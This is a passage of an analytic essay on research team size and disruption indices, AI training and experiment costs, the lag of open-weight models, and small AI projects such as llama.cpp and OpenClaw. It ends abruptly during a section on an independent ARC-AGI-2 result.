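Researchers have cited two well-known physics papers about equally often, but in different ways. Most people who cite the 1987 paper that introduced self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles collapse, don't cite the works in its reference list. But people who cite the 1995 paper on making a Bose–Einstein condensate (an extremely cold state of matter) from sodium gas nearly always also cite Bose and Einstein, who developed the theory in the 1920s. The 1995 paper helped to win a Nobel Prize, so work can be important without displacing what came before it.

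Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had turned this difference into a score, the disruption index, in a 2017 study of patents. For a paper F, the score is

DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

- N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but nothing in F's reference list.
- N_B is the number that cite both F and at least one work in its reference list.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one work in F's reference list but not F.

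The score is 1 if every later paper that cites F or its predecessors cites F but not the predecessors, and −1 if every such paper cites both. The theory paper scores 0.86 and the condensate paper −0.58.

Suppose 30 later papers cite only F (N_F), 10 cite both F and its references (N_B), and 60 cite only its references (N_R). The score is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. Now suppose F had also cited a few famous works as background, and that another 100 later papers cite one of those works but not F. N_R rises to 160 and the score falls to 20 / 200 = 0.1, though F is no less original. If five of the 30 papers that cited only F also cite one of the added works, N_F falls to 25, N_B rises to 15, and the score falls further, to 10 / 200 = 0.05.

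Wu and his co-authors found that 8.6% of papers by a single author were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by ten authors. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than average to write one of the most cited papers. As teams grew from one member to 50, average disruption fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Original people might prefer small teams, so they also compared papers by the same scientist. In an earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they estimated that about two-thirds of the effect remained.

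The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mostly in conference proceedings, which the database did not include. The evidence from papers is therefore weakest in the fields closest to software. Wu and colleagues concluded that science needs both small and large teams, and Owen-Smith told The Scientist much the same.

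### Forks as citations

Programs don't come with reference lists, so the researchers used GitHub forks in place of citations. A fork is a copy of somebody else's repository (the stored code and history of a project) that a programmer makes to work on it. The researchers defined a repository's core members as the people who had made more edits than its average contributor. They counted repository A as citing repository B if a core member of A had forked B between that person's first and last edits to A.

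Suppose a core member of a photo editor forks an image library while working on the editor. If a core member of a later project forks only the editor, the later project adds one to the editor's N_F. Forking both adds one to N_B, and forking only the library adds one to N_R. The editor therefore scores highly if later projects fork it without also forking the library.

Disruption fell as teams grew in each of the seven most popular programming languages and for both small and large programs. But only 26,900 of the 16 million repositories the researchers started with, about one in 600, had the links needed for the analysis, and those had about four links each. Of these repositories, 69% scored exactly 1, the maximum. A repository that others cite always gets this score if its own core members forked nothing, so many of these projects may have looked disruptive only because GitHub had no record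 of what they built on.

A large software team also has more core members, and all their forks count as references, so its reference list is probably longer. This would lower its score for the reason in the worked example. The later studies of this problem cover only papers, so the software result remains untested.

Forks are a poor record of how programs depend on one another. Programmers usually install a library without forking it, just as Torvalds used GCC without putting its code into Linux. They also fork projects just to submit a correction. The GitHub data cover only 2011 to 2014, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that nobody knew how evenly the site represented open-source software.

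The patent result also depends on which citations are counted. An American patent lists citations from the applicant and from the government examiner. Wu and his co-authors used only the applicants' citations, because examiners tend to cite competing inventions, not the ones an inventor built on. That is a sensible reason, but in their 2017 figures for patents from 2009, disruption rises with team size if examiners' citations are used instead.

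### The effect of longer reference lists

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, report that the average paper had nine references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. They call the resulting growth in citations "citation inflation", by analogy with printing money. As reference lists lengthen, N_R grows much faster than N_F and N_B, which pushes disruption scores towards zero. Larger teams also tend to write papers with longer reference lists, so the difference in scores between small and large teams partly reflects the length of their lists.

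The three researchers analysed 3 million papers published between 1990 and 2009 using a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Among papers with the same number of references and citations, the small-team advantage slightly reversed, with the disruption score rising by about 0.01 from one author to ten. Going from five references to 50 lowered the score by about 0.06.

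*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024) compares regular papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with longer ones published in an online-only format that the journal introduced in 2011. The editors handled both formats in the same way, and the papers had similar team sizes and citation counts, but the longer ones averaged 57 references instead of 41. The study reports that the longer papers' disruption scores were closer to zero, and that their longer reference lists accounted for the whole average difference. Longer papers could differ in other ways too, but it is hard to see why they would be so much less original.

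That second paper also covers 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. Going from two authors to 25 raised the score by only 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), which Petersen and colleagues describe as "at the level of noise". On their evidence, team size has little effect on the score in either direction.

They also object to Wu's use of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others. In Wu and his co-authors' own figures, review articles average −0.0009, which is at the 46th percentile, while the original research they review averages 0.0008, which is at the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 therefore becomes 31 percentiles. The percentiles are not wrong, and Wu and his co-authors also found that disruption fell with team size when they used the scores themselves. But a fall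 of 70 percentiles sounds much larger than the underlying change in scores.

Whether researchers should adjust for the length of the reference list is also debatable. Someone who starts a new subject may have little to cite, so a short list could reflect originality. In that case, comparing only papers with equally long lists would hide part of the difference between small and large teams.

### Five years or twenty

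Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted citations over too short a period. Petersen and his co-authors used only the citations a paper received in its first five years, but papers by small teams tend to become influential later. Researchers call papers that go unnoticed for years "sleeping beauties".

Lin and her co-authors first reproduced the critics' result with a five-year window. They then applied the same regression to papers from several years, counting citations up to 2020. Larger teams still looked more disruptive after five years, but the relationship reversed at about ten years, and small teams also looked more disruptive after 20 and 25. The regression controlled for the number of references, so longer reference lists could not easily explain the result.

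Papers from 1995 and 2015 may differ in more than how long they have had to collect citations, so the researchers also compared a short and a long window for the same 676,831 papers from 2005. They got nearly the same result. They describe the long window as twenty years, but the data in their main comparisons end in 2020, only fifteen years after those papers were published.

If software also takes ten years to show its influence, the four years of GitHub data are far too few to measure it. But programs may catch on, and go out of date, much faster than papers.

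### Deleting references

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), Junming Huang and Yu Xie of Princeton University analysed 47 million papers that had at least five references and at least one citation. They adjusted for the length of reference lists by deleting references rather than by using a regression. They left single-author papers unchanged and randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until each team size had the same mix of short and long lists. Then they recalculated every score.

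Disruption fell with team size before the deletions. Afterwards it rose with team size, whether citations were counted for two, five, ten, 20 or 30 years or without a limit. This comparison used papers published before 1990, because newer ones had not had 30 years to collect citations. Samples that included later decades gave similar results over shorter citation periods.

They also considered whether short reference lists might be a sign of originality. They shuffled the citations between papers at random, keeping roughly the same number to and from each paper. This removed any information about which papers were original, but scores still fell as reference lists grew, by about 85% as much as in the real data. Most of the fall therefore comes from the formula.

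However, deleting references can make a large team's paper look more disruptive than it was. Suppose the paper has 20 references, and only one of them is the work it really builds on. If the researchers delete half the list, there is a 50% chance that they remove this predecessor. Later papers that cite both papers would then count as citing only the team's. Papers by single authors keep all their references, so the method may favour large teams. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors a paper has as well as how many, and they don't claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive.

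Their supplementary data complicate the explanation further. In papers from the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, single authors cited more references on average than teams of any size. In the 1980s they averaged 24.7, compared with 22.3 for teams of ten or more. A few very long lists can raise an average even when most lists are short, and Huang and Xie matched the whole range of lengths. Still, much of the comparison relies on papers from a period when large teams did not have longer lists on average.

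The results also conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found small teams ahead over longer periods even after adjusting for references. The two groups studied papers from different years and used different adjustments, and Huang and Xie don't explain which difference matters. Other researchers have had little time to check the preprint, which appeared in October 2026 before its analysis code was public. Huang and Xie thank Wu and Wang for comments, but that doesn't mean either accepts the conclusion.

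### One reference at a time

Huang and Xie also propose a new score that needs no deletions. They compare a paper with one of its references, ignoring the rest of the list, and calculate the usual formula. They do this for each reference and take the average. (In practice they draw 30 references at random, with repeats allowed, which gives nearly the same answer.)

Suppose 40 later papers cite F, which has two references, A and B. Ten of the 40 also cite A, and another 60 papers cite A but not F, so F's score against A is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. Four of the 40 also cite B, and another 60 papers cite B but not F, so F's score against B is (36 − 4) / 100 = 0.32. The average of the two scores is 0.26. If no later paper cites both A and B, the standard index is (26 − 14) / 160 = 0.075.

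Adding reference C, which six of the 40 papers also cite and another 100 cite without F, brings the average to 0.24, because F scores (34 − 6) / 140 = 0.2 against C. The standard index falls to zero if there is again no overlap, because N_F and N_B are both 20. Averaging therefore stops a longer reference list from lowering the score just because it is longer.

Huang and Xie tested both scores on papers that experts had identified as breakthroughs. The figures below are the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

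| Source of the breakthroughs | Papers | Standard index | One reference at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prizes | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones (physics) | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

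The new score is clearly better at picking out celebrated papers, but this may be partly because it measures how often they are cited. Suppose a tenth of the papers that cite F also cite one of its references, and 100 others cite only the reference. If F has 40 citations, its score is (36 − 4) / 140, or about 0.23. If it has 400, its score is (360 − 40) / 500 = 0.64, even though the same proportion of the papers citing F leave out the reference. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, and so do papers by large teams. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list could not explain their results, but did not report the same check for citation counts.

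On the new score, disruption rises with team size in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s and in each of four broad areas of science. The size of the rise is unclear, because the main text gives averages of 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more, a difference of 0.06, while a calculation in the supplement gives a rise of 0.019. The standard deviation between papers is 0.152, so the first figure is about 0.4 standard deviations and the second about 0.1.

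### Nobel teams

Huang and Xie also point out that Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same fields and decades. This comparison doesn't depend on any disruption score, but a few very large collaborations can distort an average. In a set of 468 papers, one with 1,000 authors would raise the average by about two. The median would be more informative because a few very large teams would hardly affect it.

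Wu and his co-authors reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Among 877 Nobel-winning papers, they found nearly three times the usual proportion of disruptive papers by teams of three or fewer. Both results could be true if many prizes go to small teams and a few to very large ones. Wu's comparison also counts only papers with a positive score on the disputed index, so it doesn't measure the effect of team size alone. Prize committees are also imperfect judges, since their members may share the lone genius bias described earlier.

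### Team size and individual funding

Settling the dispute about papers would not show whether individual funding matters, because a small team may work inside a large institution, as Thompson and Ritchie did at Bell Labs. Wu, Wang and Evans were a team of three university researchers funded by DARPA, the US Air Force and others, according to the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. Linux soon had far more contributors than most scientific papers have authors, although many were unpaid.

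The 2019 study includes one result about funding, based on 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major public funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Small teams with this funding were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and his co-authors suggested that reviewers might prefer safe proposals, that applicants might write proposals to suit reviewers, or that a small team might feel bound by its plan once it had promised results. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint that scientists have to justify their grants with quick progress.

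But the comparison group was papers with no recorded funder, and many of their authors probably had university salaries, so they were not necessarily spending their own money or a donor's. The result also relies on the standard index and at most about ten years of citations.

These studies also leave out uncited work, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fund a project. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of single-author papers had no citations, compared with 14.5% of papers by teams of ten or more. Applying those rates to Wu's results lowers the share of single-author papers that are highly disruptive from 8.6% to about 5%, and the share for teams of ten from 1.4% to about 1.2%. This adjustment is rough because the two databases differ and some uncited items are editorials or comments.

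Huang and Xie compare papers, but a donor pays for people's time, so small teams could be the better use of a limited sum even if large teams are more disruptive per paper. If a large team's paper scores 0.25 on average and a single author's scores 0.19, ten people working separately might still produce several papers for the same money. But a ten-author paper rarely takes ten times as much work as a solo one, so we can't tell which is better value without data on hours or budgets.

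## What AI development costs, and what small experiments can still find

Few scientific papers report what the research cost, but several AI companies have recently had to tell investors how much they spend on computing. Their figures, together with outside estimates, give a fair idea of which parts of AI development a donor or a university group can afford. Either can often afford to test a new method, although this is getting more expensive, but training a frontier model costs far more than either could pay.

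### The bill for a frontier model

According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. For GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the cost and abilities of AI models, estimates that hardware accounts for 47–67% of development costs, research staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. It warned that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

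Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates of AI training costs up to July 2026. By then the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. If costs had kept growing 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run would have cost eighteen times as much as GPT-4's, so growth seems to have slowed. But the estimates are uncertain and may miss some recent runs.

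The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing an AI model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The split was similar at two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before going public. Final runs made up about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D computing spending and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

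Spending has since grown sharply. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Its computing bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026.

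### What companies, governments and donors can pay

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts, which came to at least $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July. Amazon accounts for $220 billion. Some of the total has little to do with AI, because the companies also run ordinary cloud services and Amazon builds warehouses.

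Public programmes are much smaller. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, by Epoch's estimate, so the whole fund would pay for little more than half of one. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 AI chips. OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 300 times as many. (The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip.)

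State and company spending are hard to separate in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Companies also produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. This share partly reflects how people choose "notable" models, since a model that matches the best in the world is likely to be both notable and expensive.

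Within four years, OpenAI needed more money than it expected donors to give. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and received about $130 million in gifts over several years, mostly from a few rich people. In 2019 its leaders set up a for-profit arm because they expected to need billions, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. By the definitions used here, OpenAI started as an individually funded project and became a corporate programme. Few founders will raise as much from donors, and even $130 million would now pay for less than two days of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined spending on computing.

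Denain and Wu convert training compute into dollars in the way described earlier, but allow for chips running below their top speed:

cost = C / (S × u × 3,600) × p

where C is training compute, S is the chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and p is the rental price per chip-hour. They use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for S, 0.15–0.35 for u in ordinary training and $1.50–3.00 for p. On those assumptions, a donor's $1 million buys between 1.8 × 10²³ and 8.3 × 10²³ operations, or 1–4% of what OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.

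The table applies the formula to five models. The compute estimates and scores come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number.

| Model | Developer and date | Operations | Cost of renting the same computing | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $25–118 million | 122–126 (two versions) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google DeepMind, June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | $0.5–2.4 million | 120 |
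| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4–19 million | 133 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $79–371 million | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $7–33 million | 148 |

These costs leave out salaries and failed experiments. They are also too low for models trained partly by trial and error, because that kind of training leaves chips idle more often. Even so, a wealthy individual could pay for a final training run like DeepSeek-V3's. A university group could rent eight chips for a year for $105,000–210,000, about the size of the energy grants that Howell studied, but those chips would take decades to repeat the run.

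### Discoveries on eight chips

Inventing a better training method can cost far less than training a leading model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations had needed no more operations than training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have allowed about half. Barnett concluded that governments probably couldn't slow AI progress much by limiting researchers' computing power alone.

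The transformer is the most important innovation on the list, and its inventors trained each model in their 2017 paper on a single machine with eight chips. At the rental prices above, the same number of operations would now cost between $50 and $225. FlashAttention, which university researchers introduced in 2022, speeds up a central step in the transformer by moving less data in and out of a chip's slower memory. Its experiments would cost roughly $750–3,500. FlashAttention gives mathematically the same answer as the slower method, so its inventors didn't need to train a huge model to show that it worked.

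However, many innovations meet one of Barnett's limits but exceed the other. Methods for spreading a training run across many chips may need few operations, but researchers can only test them properly on many chips. About a dozen of the 36 entries in his table clearly fit within both limits. University researchers produced five of that dozen, compared with two of the other 24, which suggests that they contribute most where experiments need few operations and few chips.

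Companies produced the remaining 29 innovations, and Barnett's table lists none by an independent programmer. So his results show that small experiments can matter, but provide weak evidence for individual funding. The transformer's inventors had Google salaries and colleagues who understood the problem, and an independent team would have had to spend much more than $225 to get the same.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts and later work to check that a method still helps in large models. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips may use more than they need. If chips were scarce, they would probably run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner.

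The cost of these experiments is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed hardly any operations, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of a typical innovation has been almost doubling each year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would use 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $1.2–5.6 million at the rental prices above. A large foundation could pay for a few such experiments, but most individual donors could not. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from ideas getting harder to test and how much from companies having more chips to use.

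### Gains that grow with the size of the model

A small experiment may also fail to show how valuable a method is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern transformer with older ones, then measured how much more computing it needed to predict text equally well. Most individual improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM, the main earlier design, to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

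They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these results to the larger budgets of 2023 gave even an early form of the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

The second gain that grew with scale came from a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended a rule that favoured larger models, partly because they had based it on models that were too small. Google DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected it in 2022. The two rules work about equally well for small models, but at the scale of training in 2023, the new one reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7. Together with the smaller improvements, these two changes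 give a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

The 3,360 figure relies on a long extrapolation. With the usual 20 tokens of training text per weight, the largest transformer in the experiments would need about 10¹⁷ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, more than 100,000 times as many. Better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data, which could explain part of the difference between 3,360 and 22,000.

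If they are broadly right, companies gain much more than small developers from the same published idea. They also note that some methods might look useless in a small test and work well only in a large model. A team with eight chips would discard such a method. The transformer, however, was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny models, so a small team could have noticed its promise. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of a discovery that needed scale, because its experiments used about 10²³ operations, roughly 2,600 times as many as the transformer paper's.

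Both studies are examples of research that donors can afford. Barnett works at MIRI, the charity that Yudkowsky co-founded, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work by Gundlach and colleagues.

### How quickly a given ability gets cheaper

Better methods also help groups that invent nothing, because they reduce the computing needed to match an older model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 103 transformers with 127 earlier models and estimated that newer methods cut the computing needed to predict text equally well by a factor of about 3 a year. Other researchers who use scores on tests of ability get a factor of about 6, and estimates of how quickly followers catch up with a given model range from 16 to 60.

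These estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful. Developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by rewarding correct answers, which can raise its test scores without making it much better at predicting text. The higher estimates also include better training data and anything trailing developers learn from leading ones.

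The result also depends on which models are compared. In the table of five models, DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computing after 21 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gemma 2 9B came close to GPT-4's lower-scoring version with about a forty-ninth of the computing after 15 months, a factor of about 21 a year. However, Google trained Gemma 2 9B to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and its 4.3 × 10²³ operations don't include the computing used to train that larger model.

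Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and somebody repeats it three years later with better methods. The table ignores changes in hardware prices.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times (the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' total) | $10.8 million |
| 3 times | $3.7 million |
| 6 times | $460,000 |
| 16 times | $24,000 |
| 60 times | $460 |

If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, a rich donor can eventually afford a company's project, and if it falls by a factor of 16, a keen amateur can. The last row is hard to believe for a model trained from scratch, which suggests that nobody should extrapolate the fastest rates over several years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gains depend on scale, they may also shrink as the cost falls, because cheaper runs are smaller.

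Followers have to experiment too. If final runs make up 12–23% of their spending on research computing, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, a $3.7 million run implies a total of roughly $16–30 million. In theory, followers should need fewer experiments, because they can read published papers or learn from a rival's success that something is possible. They can also train on answers from a leading model. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle whether followers need fewer experiments.

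### Four months behind

Small groups rarely have to repeat a training run, because they can download the weights of models that others have trained. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from the start of January to late May, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no model in the world was clearly better. The lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the best model from the earlier date.

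The lag has varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable open model trained to reason at length before answering, appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch put the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at three months.

Four months probably understates the lag for many practical purposes. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were 6–7 months behind at finding and exploiting security holes in October 2026.

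The four months also measure how far some companies trail others, because most of the leading open models come from companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Meta, Google and OpenAI have released open weights as well. Falcon-40B, from a government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi, is one of the exceptions in Epoch's data, but it scored more than 20 points below the original GPT-4, which had come out two months earlier. An individual who builds on an open model therefore relies on a corporate programme, much as Torvalds relied on GCC and published descriptions of Unix. Open licences generally can't be withdrawn from people who already have the weights, but a company can keep its next model closed.

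This dependence may not matter much to someone who only wants to use a model. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A small group can adapt such a model to a rare language or study how it works without paying for a large training run.

### When being first matters

For many purposes it makes sense to wait. If an AI capability is worth $10 million a year to its users, having it four months earlier is worth about $3.3 million (using the b × T formula for a head start). Spending $100 million to be first wouldn't make sense for those users, though a company might still do it to win customers before its rivals.

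A head start matters more if the first good method becomes a standard, as the transformer did when companies designed software and chips around it. An individual or a university group can still hope to find such a method first, since the decisive experiment may need only a few chips. It is much harder for them to be first to train a model with a new capability, because that usually requires both the latest methods and a frontier budget.

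Timing also matters when someone could use the capability to cause harm. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before the corrected version reached users. If closed models can find security holes six months before open ones, defenders have six months to repair them, provided the companies give them access to the models. Volunteers who maintain shared software can't count on getting that access. Researchers who study dangerous AI behaviour have a similar problem, because a behaviour that first appears in a closed model may already affect the public by the time it appears in an open one.

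## Reports on small AI projects since 2023

People who can't afford to train a frontier model can still write software that makes other people's models more useful. Most of the small AI projects that became well known after 2023 were software of this kind, though a few groups found ways to train their own models. As with older software, few people write about the projects that failed.

### A language model on a laptop

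Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Most people still couldn't run them because Meta's software required Nvidia chips. In March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp, which ran LLaMA on a MacBook. He wrote in his notes that it "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026).

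Llama.cpp stores each weight less precisely, a technique called quantisation. The smallest LLaMA model has about 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The file that Willison ran on his laptop that month was about 4 gigabytes. A smaller file fits on a cheaper machine, and the model runs faster because the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory for every token. However, the model loses some accuracy.

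Gerganov did only the last step of the work that evening. He had already written ggml, a library for running neural networks on ordinary processors, and had used it to run OpenAI's speech recognition model. Meta had paid for the expensive part, which was training the models. Its largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, which would cost roughly $0.7–3 million at the rental prices used earlier.

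Gerganov first worked on llama.cpp in his own time. In June 2023 he founded a company, ggml.ai, with early funding from two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, so llama.cpp stayed individually funded for almost three years. Without him, something similar would probably have appeared within months. Other programmers were quantising LLaMA in the same weeks, mostly for Nvidia graphics cards, and by May a university group had released a program that ran language models on many kinds of hardware, including phones. Llama.cpp's file format may matter more than its head start, because people now commonly use the format to share quantised models, and popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on Gerganov's code.

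In February 2026 Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Lilly (2026) reports in *It's Official*. The sale had not closed by 28 October, when Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, described questions from the US Justice Department about whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, would then employ Gerganov's team, whose software is one of the best-known ways to run AI models without those chips.

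### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, could afford to work without pay. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, he spent 13 years building a company that made software for displaying PDF files and left with a reported €100 million. He says he produced the first version of OpenClaw in an hour by describing what he wanted to an AI coding tool. Roytburg counts it as his 44th AI-related project, and most of the others are little known.

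OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. It runs continuously on the user's computer, manages email, controls a web browser and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one, usually from a large company. Its original name, Clawdbot, led to a dispute with Anthropic because it sounded like Anthropic's Claude.

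Steinberger recorded the first change to OpenClaw's code on 25 November 2025. Willison noted that by mid-February 600 people had contributed 10,000 changes and 196,000 GitHub users had starred the project. Stars measure attention better than use, because people can star a project without using it. Roytburg reports that running the project was costing Steinberger up to $10,000 a month, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Hired the OpenClaw Guy* gives $10,000–20,000.

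Researchers soon found many security faults. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. The number is high partly because so many people were looking. But a fault can do serious damage in a program that can read someone's email and run commands on their computer. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes industry warnings, government advisories and confirmed breaches, all within three months. It also cites tests that found significant weaknesses in all six of the OpenClaw-family agents examined, including companies' adaptations of Steinberger's idea, such as KimiClaw from the Chinese company Moonshot.

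Somebody else would probably have released a similar agent before long. Battelle (2026), in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, recalls that Google, Apple, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were all trying to build agents by the end of 2024. He had predicted that agents for booking travel or managing a calendar would not work while they depended on those companies' business models. OpenClaw gives his view some support because its developer had nothing to sell. A large company may also have hesitated to release a program with so many faults and so much access to people's files. If so, Steinberger was early partly because he let his users take a risk that a company would have avoided, and the harm from the breaches reduces the project's counterfactual impact.

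On 15 February 2026, 82 days after the first change, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. At $10,000–20,000 a month, OpenClaw had cost him at most about $54,000 by then, so he was hardly running out of money. He was short of time and energy, having handled the legal and security work himself, and had nearly deleted the project. He wrote on his blog that he wanted access to the newest models and research and did not want to build another large company. In September he used about $10 million worth of AI output, according to *Chancen der KI*, an interview in the Austrian magazine *trend*. That is 500 to 1,000 times OpenClaw's monthly cost, although the $10 million is his own estimate and OpenAI's real cost was probably lower.

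### Nine days in the lead

On 3 February 2026 a system by Johan Land, an independent developer, led ARC-AGI-2, one of the best-known tests of AI reasoning, with a score of 72.9%. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Nine days after Land's result, Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

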